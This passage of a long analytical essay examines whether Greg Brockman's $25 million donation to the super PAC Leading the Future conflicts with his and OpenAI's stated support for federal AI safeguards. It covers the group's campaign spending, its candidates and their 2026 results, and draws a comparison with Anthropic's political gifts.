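The industry may set a common standard itself. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing their own body since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Its planned tasks include deciding how companies should report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the developers would have to create it without the government. Görgen wrote in October that it was not yet clear whether the body would become part of the White House accord or exist alongside it.

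### What Brockman has said for himself

Brockman signed the accord but does not seem to have said much about it. Articles by the Associated Press and Reuters place him at the meeting but do not quote him. The Associated Press quoted Amodei on the risks of the technology, and Reuters described Trump pulling Zuckerberg forward to explain the companies' promises to reporters.

Brockman's better-known statements of 2026, from February, May and June, were about his political donations. He did not mention audits, testing or a federal law in them, at least in the published extracts. Chris Lehane borrowed a phrase from Brockman in a September post, but the request for mandatory rules in that post was Lehane's, made on the company's behalf.

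His record on safeguards in 2026 therefore rests mainly on his signing the accord, which he did as OpenAI's representative. The closing sentence commits "each of our companies", so OpenAI is responsible for keeping the promise and would remain so if Brockman left. An executive can sign such a document because his company has decided to, whatever his own view. If Brockman personally wanted a binding law, he could easily show it, for example by endorsing the FRONTIER Act under his own name or asking Congress to make the accord's audits compulsory.

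Brockman's signature may still mean more than a lobbyist's would. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its new models adequately during tests. Managers told them that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. According to Görgen's account of the article, the employees said Brockman was the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions. If they were right, he will be among those who have to put the accord's first layer into practice, and an auditor who found that OpenAI's monitoring had failed would partly be judging his work.

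## What Leading the Future asked for and whom it supported

Leading the Future (LTF) has been much less specific than OpenAI about the federal law it wants. In its August 2025 launch statement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), LTF promised to promote policies that "unlock" the benefits of AI and to oppose efforts that compromise those benefits by "unduly constraining or delaying AI development". The statement covers economic growth, national security and competition with China, but it does not propose that AI companies test their models, hire auditors, report incidents or take on any other safety duty.

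"Unduly" implies that Leading the Future would accept some constraints, but the group gave no examples. It planned for its nonprofits to produce legislative scorecards, which would have required deciding which bills went too far.

LTF's leaders have since described the law more warmly but added little detail. In May 2026, Josh Vlasto, who runs the group with Zac Moffatt, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI", which he said would create jobs for American workers. In October, LTF's spokesperson used nearly the same phrase to Rozen, replacing "smart" with "responsible". Vlasto also told CNBC that Congress needed to act urgently because people were adopting AI quickly while the technology was still young. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) says LTF wants a national approach to AI "standards and safeguards", which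 is the closest any of these descriptions comes to a safety rule.

The only definite element of the framework is pre-emption of state law. Citation Needed, a tracker critical of LTF, describes the group's main goal in its profile *Leading the Future* as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on subjects such as consumer protection and liability. If that is right, LTF wants to override more state law than OpenAI, which asked Congress in its June blueprint to override only state laws on frontier safety risks.

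LTF supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary on 2 June, Fox News reported, and praised him as one of the "proven legislative champions" on AI. Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. LTF backed him before the bill existed, so it wasn't endorsing the bill, and it may have liked him mainly for his work on pre-emption. Still, its support for him is some evidence that the group didn't back only opponents of federal safety rules.

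### From fighting state laws to endorsing two of them

LTF set up Build American AI in October 2025 to press for federal rather than state regulation, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. The two groups then ran a $10 million campaign for pre-emption, according to Transformer.

By June 2026, Leading the Future (LTF) and Build American AI had both endorsed state safety laws. Build American AI backed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and LTF backed New York's RAISE Act. This was a noticeable change for LTF, which had complained at its launch about a "patchwork" of rules.

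The endorsements of the RAISE Act and SB 315 came too late to help either bill pass, because New York had already adopted the first and the Illinois legislature had already passed the second. Build American AI also objected to the third-party audits in SB 315. That objection is the clearest position the network has taken on any particular safety duty.

The endorsements also did not require LTF to give up on pre-emption. OpenAI supports the same two laws while asking Congress to override them. But the endorsements do make it harder for LTF to tell Congress that the RAISE Act would cripple the industry.

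Transformer attributes some of the tension in LTF's messages to its donors. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed state AI laws, and another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. LTF therefore sided with OpenAI on these two laws, against a group funded by LTF's largest donor. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance explained such changes less charitably, telling Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

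Despite the endorsements, Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting candidates who want fewer rules and campaigned against the RAISE Act's co-author.

### Advertisements that left out AI

LTF's advertisements often gave no indication of its views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. LTF's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". An advertisement in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

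KION reported that LTF's Republican affiliate, American Mission, had already called Gober a Trump conservative in one of the network's first advertisements, which did not mention AI directly. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas were running other advertisements that did not mention AI. Even so, most of the AI money in the state supported candidates who had indicated they wanted fewer rules for the industry.

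The two affiliates took opposite sides on Trump on behalf of the same donors. That is a sensible way to win primaries in both parties, since each party's voters care more about Trump than about pre-emption. But it makes a victory for McAdams or Gober very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

Some of the network's online messages hid their source altogether. Build American AI admitted in June 2026 that a vendor was behind the anonymous X accounts, but it did not say who had asked for them or whether the nonprofit's leaders knew. Transformer reported that Taylor Lorenz, who helped expose the accounts, had earlier uncovered an LTF-linked campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages, and that the agency running it told her it reported directly to Vlasto. That campaign was separate, so the agency's statement doesn't establish that he knew about the X accounts.

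The timing was bad for OpenAI, which days earlier had asked groups lobbying on AI not to use "astroturfing" (disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public support). It made that request in the post that distanced it from LTF.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF spent more on opposing Alex Bores than on supporting any candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, 22% of the network's spending on federal candidates, according to Citation Needed's figures.

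He was also the only candidate the network spent money to oppose, so he was probably the target of an early advertisement that KION described only as aimed at a New York candidate. KION presented that advertisement and the one for Gober as illustrating a divide over AI regulation, at a time when the Trump administration was arguing that state rules could hold the industry back.

The groups that wanted stricter rules spent much more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. The published totals differ because they include different groups.

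| Money in the Bores race | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | $8.2 million | Think Big (Citation Needed) |
| For Bores | About $15 million | The Public First network (Stan) |
| For Bores | More than $19 million | All groups favouring safeguards (Fearn) |
| For and against | $21.3 million | The LTF and Public First networks only (Sledge) |
| For and against | About $27 million | All outside spending (Fearn) |

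The $15 million figure for Public First comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Subtracting Think Big's share from Sledge's total for the two networks leaves only about $13 million for Public First, perhaps because he used different filings. Fearn's larger figure includes other groups, such as Dream NYC, which spent about $2.5 million. By her count, Bores's supporters outspent LTF by more than two to one.

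Bores still narrowly lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. LTF therefore kept a leading advocate of AI regulation out of Congress but did not replace him with an opponent of it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the day's primaries had hardly silenced candidates who wanted safety rules, and that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

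It is hard to know whether Bores lost because of LTF's spending. In a close race, $8.2 million of advertising against him could easily have moved enough votes to matter. But a larger sum was spent on his side, and without it he might have lost by more. Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate in that district.

LTF had apparently endorsed the RAISE Act before the primary. Transformer reported the endorsement when the network had spent a little over $18 million on campaign advertisements, and NPR put its spending at $23.5 million the day before the vote, which suggests the endorsement came first. If so, LTF was paying to defeat Bores while supporting the law he co-wrote. The group might answer that it objected to what he would do next, such as voting against pre-emption, but it would then need to explain which of his federal proposals went too far.

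### Barr, Letlow and McKinney

Rozen wrote that LTF was spending millions to elect members of Congress "who oppose restrictions on the technology". She named three Republicans it was supporting, whose positions differ slightly.

| Candidate | Seat | Spending by LTF's network | Position that Rozen reported | What the candidate rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Barr | Senate, Kentucky | $676,368 in the primary; less than $985,500 in total | Congress should stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules | State laws |
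| Julia Letlow | Senate, Louisiana | $1.2 million | Opposes "heavy-handed" regulation | Not specified |
| Amanda McKinney | House, Washington state | Less than $985,500 | Opposes "heavy-handed" regulation | Not specified |

(The upper limits for Barr and McKinney follow from Citation Needed's list of the network's eight largest recipients of support or opposition, which ends at $985,500 and includes neither of them.)

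Barr has taken the clearest position, telling the Lexington Herald-Leader in March that he supports a federal law pre-empting state AI regulation. That puts him against laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he could still support federal audits, as OpenAI does.

On their campaign websites, Letlow and McKinney each describe the regulation they oppose with a label that almost nobody would defend. Neither label identifies a law or distinguishes state rules from federal ones. A candidate who opposes "heavy-handed" regulation might support the FRONTIER Act as a light alternative or reject it as heavy-handed.

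On this evidence, none of the three has ruled out federal safeguards. Rozen's description fits them only if "restrictions" includes state laws, or if "heavy-handed" is a polite way of rejecting regulation in general, which it may be. But LTF also endorsed three Democrats in May who had said that AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment, Axios reported. Those endorsements weaken Blaettler's claim that LTF's "sole purpose" was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation. The group seems to have required its candidates to support a national framework, which politicians with very different ideas about safety could do.

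LTF's money was a small part of what helped Barr win his primary in May. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that LTF had announced $750,000 for him for the primary and general elections, and Citation Needed recorded $676,368 from American Mission in the primary. CREW, a watchdog group, traced more than $14 million supporting him in the primary, about 20 times American Mission's amount, to a network of nonprofits that conceal their donors. CREW also noted that news outlets had identified Trump's endorsement as a key factor. Barr had needed the help because a rival conservative group had been attacking him over immigration with an advertisement titled "Amnesty Andy", according to Axios' *GOP fight to replace McConnell turns ugly over immigration* (2026).

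Trump mattered at least as much in Louisiana. He backed Letlow to replace Senator Bill Cassidy, a fellow Republican who had voted to convict him at his 2021 impeachment trial. Cassidy lost in the first round in May, and Letlow beat the state treasurer, John Fleming, in a runoff on 27 June, according to AP's *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (2026). Transformer's tracker shows that American Mission had spent $467,138 on her before the runoff, and Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists another $88,913 spent two days before the vote.

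Barr and Letlow very probably won in November too. Neither is on the list of the crypto and AI industries' defeats that Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, published the morning after the vote. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes a Kansas Senate race where AI groups had spent just $81,000, so it is unlikely to have left out a loss by Letlow or by Barr, whose race had attracted $8.7 million from the PACs White tracks. McKinney is not on the list either, but her result is harder to infer. In Washington the top two primary candidates advance to November whatever their party, so a Republican can lose to another Republican in a seat that nobody regards as competitive.

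### Spending and results after the election

LTF's network spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races, in 243 expenditures, according to Citation Needed's tally of FEC records. That was nearly half of the $79 million that Stan reports for all AI super PACs, which spent money on 68 seats.

| | In support | In opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $10.6 million (28%) | $8.2 million (22%) |
| Republicans | $18.8 million (50%) | $0 |

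Republicans received most of the money the network spent supporting candidates. But the network also spent $8.2 million opposing Bores in a Democratic primary, so it divided its money almost equally between helping Republicans and influencing which Democrats won.

The total leaves out Build American AI's issue advertising and LTF's spending on state elections. For example, LTF helped fund a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The main super PAC had raised about $75 million and, according to Stan, ended the campaign with just over $20 million. About $17 million must therefore have gone to things other than federal candidates, such as state races, running costs and the nonprofit.

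The network spent most of its money on primaries. It spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites. Sledge calculated in late October that the LTF and Public First networks had put just 5% of their combined direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

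The candidate LTF spent the most to support that autumn was Darline Graham, the Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White first put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Stan put it at $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed later put it at $5.2 million. About half the increase could reflect filings that arrived after White wrote.

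Jesse Jackson Jr., another candidate the network backed, lost a Democratic primary in Illinois despite $1.4 million of support. In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout won her Republican primary with the help of $509,000 from American Mission, then lost in November after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. Aaron Flint, also backed by the network, was in a Montana race still too close to call on 4 November.

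LTF's win rate depends heavily on what is counted. In July, CNBC reported that 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come and only Jackson defeated, a success rate of 96% in the decided contests. After November the rate was at most 94% (47 of 50 races), even counting Bores's defeat as a win and assuming that only Graham, Jackson and Buckhout lost. The record is worse in dollars, because those three received about $7.1 million, which means at least 24% of LTF's spending in support of candidates went to people who lost.

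Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", which was self-serving. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry had lost. Public First had also spent more on Bores than LTF had spent against him. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the wider cause was a strong election for the Democrats, who won control of Congress.

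### Why a win does not show that the money decided it

The higher-spending candidate wins more than 90% of House races, according to research by the nonprofit OpenSecrets cited by Fortune (2026). But many of those races pit a popular incumbent against an opponent with no real chance, and donors tend to give to candidates who are already ahead. Campaign finance experts therefore tend to see money as more a symptom of a strong campaign than a cause.

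A super PAC can achieve a high win rate without changing any results by mostly supporting likely winners. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. If its advertisements have no effect, it should still expect 38 wins from the first group and five from the second, for a win rate of 86%.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, followed the same pattern. Its spokesman claimed a win rate of about 92% for 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separates the races by how close they were and finds that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates. White calls the support for favourites a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly politicians and makes the group look more powerful than it is.

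Some of LTF's early victories fit that description. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann. Both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote in their primaries. On that basis, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that their races "were never close".

A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, which then effectively chooses the member of Congress. LTF spent $1.1 million supporting two Georgia Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who won nominations for seats that Axios expected to stay safely Republican. LTF did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, and its money could have made a difference in these two. To find out whether it did, one would need to compare polls taken before and after the advertisements ran, or similar races with and without LTF's money, rather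 than rely on a list of winners.

Losses do not prove that the money was wasted, either. Graham might have lost by more without it, and even effective advertising might not have been enough for her to win in an election that went so badly for Republicans. Axios had judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the advertisements that never mentioned AI make its effect even harder to isolate.

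The spending may have influenced politicians even where it did not change a result, though White thinks the crypto super PACs' defeats in 2026 gave legislators less reason to fear them. A member of Congress considering an AI bill can now look at both Bores, who lost after LTF spent $8.2 million against him, and Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina against a candidate with about $5 million of LTF's support. In October, before the votes came in, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

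## Whether the public call and the donation contradict each other

The charge that Brockman funds opposition to the safeguards he publicly supports rests mainly on Leading the Future's spending. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that the industry leaders now giving lip service to regulation are "the same leaders who stood up a super PAC" to fight candidates who want it. The published quotation doesn't name Brockman, but he was the subject of Rozen's article.

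Set out step by step, the critics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. Brockman supports binding federal safeguards for AI.
2. His money helps to elect people who would block those safeguards.
3. He knew this when he gave the money, or could easily have found out.
4. His support for safeguards is therefore either insincere or ineffective.

The conclusion could be accusing Brockman of insincerity, because he doesn't want the rules, or of ineffectiveness, because he wants them but has helped to prevent them.

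### How much Brockman has asked for

Most of the calls for binding rules came from OpenAI and Chris Lehane. Brockman's own clearest remark came in July 2026, in the Fortune interview *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* (Shontell, 2026). Shontell asked him about a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an oversight body resembling FINRA. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency supervises it.

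Brockman called the idea "quite good" and said something like it seemed a good way to "balance innovation and safety". If he meant a body with FINRA's powers, he was endorsing binding regulation, since an AI company could not opt out. But he didn't mention any powers, and "FINRA-like" could also describe a voluntary industry group. The benefit he stressed was certainty for developers, because a vacuum "slows everyone down". When Shontell asked how to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, he talked about getting AI tools to the people who defend computer systems, not about rules.

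The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July, the day of the interview, but the published transcript, which Fortune edited for length, does not mention it.

Brockman has therefore expressed mild support for some kind of oversight and signed a voluntary accord. Critics can still argue that it is fair to assume he accepts his company's support for mandatory rules, since he is its president and has not dissented. That is reasonable, but the charge of hypocrisy is weaker because he has promised little himself.

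### Whether LTF's candidates would block the rules

LTF responds that it also wants regulation, through a "strong, responsible" national framework. That phrase is too vague to test, so the table below compares each position with OpenAI's proposals on four specific measures. It uses OpenAI's proposals because Brockman has published none of his own.

| Measure | OpenAI's proposals | White House accord | LTF and Build American AI | Barr, Letlow and McKinney |
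|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Mandatory every year for large frontier developers | Partial agreement: outside auditors, but voluntary | Conflict: Build American AI objected to the audits in Illinois's SB 315 | Silence |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory, with written notice to the victims of a break-in | Silence | Implied agreement, through endorsements of state laws | Silence |
| Evaluation before release | CAISI tests the most capable models but cannot block them | Silence on government tests; companies monitor their own models | Silence | Silence |
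| Pre-emption of state laws | Only on frontier safety, once a federal framework is in place | Silence | Agreement on the aim, conflict on the order | Barr agrees on the aim; silence from Letlow and McKinney |

The only plain conflict over a safety duty is about audits, and it comes from LTF's nonprofit arm, not from a candidate. The agreement on incident reporting is also limited. LTF has not proposed a duty to report incidents, but it belatedly endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which provides for public reporting on safety incidents, according to OpenAI's summary of its own policy positions (2026).

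Pre-emption is the issue on which LTF could most damage OpenAI's plan. OpenAI supports overriding state laws only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", but LTF, according to Hashim and Irwin, has not insisted on one. Overriding state laws without such a framework would immediately create the gap in oversight that Khan feared even under OpenAI's version.

The order also affects the bargaining. While companies face laws in California, New York and Illinois, they have a reason to accept federal audits in exchange for a single set of rules. If Congress gave them pre-emption first, they would have much less reason to accept anything afterwards. A candidate like Barr could therefore make binding safeguards less likely by voting for pre-emption on its own, without voting against an audit.

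LTF's record is mixed for two politicians who aren't in the table. It supported Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would require audits, but spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The evidence that LTF tried to keep a supporter of safeguards out of Congress is stronger than the evidence that it filled Congress with people who would block them.

A donor might also have valued LTF for other reasons. Yildirim reported that the group opposes moratoriums on building data centres. OpenAI opposes them too, and is one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new organisation that will work with local politicians to prevent such bans. Someone could consistently want both more data centres and stricter audits. But a donor can't fund only the part of LTF's programme he likes unless LTF agrees to keep his money separate.

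### What he could have known in September 2025

Brockman had good reason to know LTF's general direction when he gave. He had joined the talks about industry-friendly policies that preceded its launch. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the group would align itself with the pro-industry views of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. The Brockmans' money arrived 17 days after that article appeared.

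Even without a list of targets, Brockman could easily have foreseen that a group with LTF's aims might attack the sponsor of a state safety law. He could not have known everything LTF would do with the money over the next year, including how much it would spend on each race.

The better reply is that the Brockmans gave the money more than a year before Greg Brockman signed the accord, and almost nine months before OpenAI published its blueprint for federal rules. The donation was consistent with OpenAI's politics in 2025, when the company was still lobbying against California's SB 53.

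If Brockman changed his mind after donating, the donation is poor evidence of hypocrisy. But the timing excuses only his decision to give. LTF was still spending in October 2026, after OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules and Brockman had signed the accord.

### What he did about it afterwards

Brockman's strongest defence is that he withheld a second $25 million, a large sum, which suggests he did not fully support Leading the Future. But the reason he gave was the distraction to the company, and he told only employees, in a private Slack message. That would not have helped a legislator worried about becoming the group's next target.

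He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of LTF's spending decisions. Its methods were open to criticism at the time. Obsolete reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. LTF said that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

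It is unclear whether Brockman had any of this in mind, and disagreement over tactics doesn't answer a complaint about LTF's aims.

A donor also has little formal control over money he has already given. Brockman couldn't make LTF return his donation, and LTF told Transformer that its two leaders make all the decisions. Obsolete asks whether Brockman and Lehane were really "powerless to redirect or stop it", and neither man appears to have answered.

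He did at least have some influence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, LTF reported $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election. That was $9 million more than the Brockmans had given in total, so LTF could still have changed how it spent a great deal of money. If one of its two main donors had said publicly that LTF should support mandatory audits, its leaders would have found that hard to ignore, especially if they still hoped for the second payment.

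Critics can therefore point out that Brockman does not appear to have publicly disowned LTF as of early December 2026. No statement from him on the subject seems to have come to light since his spokesperson declined to comment in October.

There is also no public sign that he has given money to LTF's opponents, though a gift to a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors could have gone unnoticed. Even a much smaller donation could have made a difference to them, because 3% of what the couple gave LTF would have doubled the receipts that Guardrails Alliance reported up to 30 June.

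His silence is still weak evidence of what he thinks. He might agree with LTF, or he might regret the gift and want the coverage to end before OpenAI goes public. Attacking LTF would also mean attacking a project of Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor. And supporting regulation doesn't oblige him to fund a particular super PAC. His refusal to comment is harder to defend, because he could tell voters in one sentence whether he still wants LTF's candidates to win.

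### Inconsistent, insincere or counterproductive

Critics often run together three accusations, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

To show that Brockman is logically inconsistent, critics would need two conflicting statements of his about the same rule, made at about the same time, such as that Congress should require audits and that it should not. His remarks are too general to contradict each other. His donation doesn't count as a statement of his views on a rule, since people regularly give to parties whose policies they only partly support.

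Critics can't show that Brockman is insincere without evidence of what he wants. A message asking LTF to fight audits, sent while OpenAI was publicly requesting them, would come close to proof. So would colleagues' testimony that he had argued against the company's proposals in private, but no evidence of either kind is public.

Blaettler says executives started to praise regulation because voters want it. This fits the timing of OpenAI's shift, but so does OpenAI's own explanation, that its models had become more capable and more dangerous. An executive would sign the same accord and give the same interviews in either case, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

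Brockman's actions would be more revealing when supporting safeguards conflicts with his or OpenAI's interests. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have designed it differently. If the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reintroduce it in the new Congress and OpenAI lobbies for it with its fines intact, that would be evidence of the company's commitment. It would be evidence of Brockman's only if he also spoke for the bill himself or gave money to support it.

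Critics can accuse Brockman of working against his stated aim without evidence about his beliefs, because a sincere supporter of audits could do this by mistake. They would have to show what Leading the Future did with the money and that its actions made binding safeguards less likely.

LTF's actions are fairly clear. Its network campaigned for pre-emption, objected to audits in Illinois and advertised against Bores. The couple supplied about a third of the super PAC's money, so their proportional share of that advertising would be roughly $2.7 million.

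The effect is much less certain, because the winner of Bores's race had also campaigned on AI safety and Congress passed neither pre-emption nor safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores said the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Of the three accusations, only this one has real support, and only in a modest form. Brockman helped pay for a campaign that worked against some of the rules his company later requested, and he has not publicly tried to change what the campaign does. This does not show that he prevented the country from adopting those rules.

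### Anthropic's gifts as a comparison

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has instead funded Public First Action, a group that opposes federal pre-emption. On 21 July, it announced that it was giving the group $20 million, on top of the $20 million it had given in February (Anthropic, 2026).

Rozen called Public First Action a political action committee, but it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). 501(c)(4)s are social welfare organisations, which may do some election work as long as it is not their main purpose. Axios reported in April that Public First Action is tied to three super PACs. Unlike them, it does not have to name its donors.

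| Donor | Recipient | Legal form | Amount | Can the money pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | Super PAC | $25 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | At least $40 million | No, under the terms of the gifts |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | Super PAC | $1 million | Yes |

Because Anthropic gave in its own name, the donation clearly represents the company's position, and the company can't later disown it as an executive's private affair. Anthropic also published its reasons. In a February press release quoted in Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), it said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposing efforts like Public First Action's.

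Anthropic's gifts broadly match what it says it wants from government, which includes independent evaluation of models, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way to slow or block the release of dangerous models. If OpenAI had given $25 million to LTF in its own name, it would have had to explain why it was funding a group whose nonprofit arm objected to audits that OpenAI supported.

A match shows that Anthropic is consistent, but the company could still profit from the rules even if its executives sincerely believe they would prevent catastrophes. For example, in the July announcement Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic presents these measures as matters of national security, but they would also hold back Chinese companies that compete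 with it.

The ban on using the money in elections is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a group has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it another $20 million for education only. The group can now pay for all its planned education with the gift and spend its own $20 million on elections. That would double its election spending, although none of the company's money would go to a campaign.

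Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened at Public First Action. One week after news of Anthropic's first gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the group's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores. The arm may have raised all of that money from other donors.

Those other donors are mostly unknown. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. In April, Axios described Anthropic as its only disclosed donor. Even after the July gift, Anthropic's share was at most about 40%. LTF's super PAC is more open about its funding than Public First Action, because anyone can look up its donors.

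Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made a personal donation to a super PAC. Public First received his $1 million in May and may spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anyone who rejects "personal capacity" as an answer from Brockman should reject it from Amodei too. Amodei has less to explain, because he gave much less and his money supports the policies that he and his company ask for in public. But like Brockman, he leads a company that could gain if candidates his money supports are elected.
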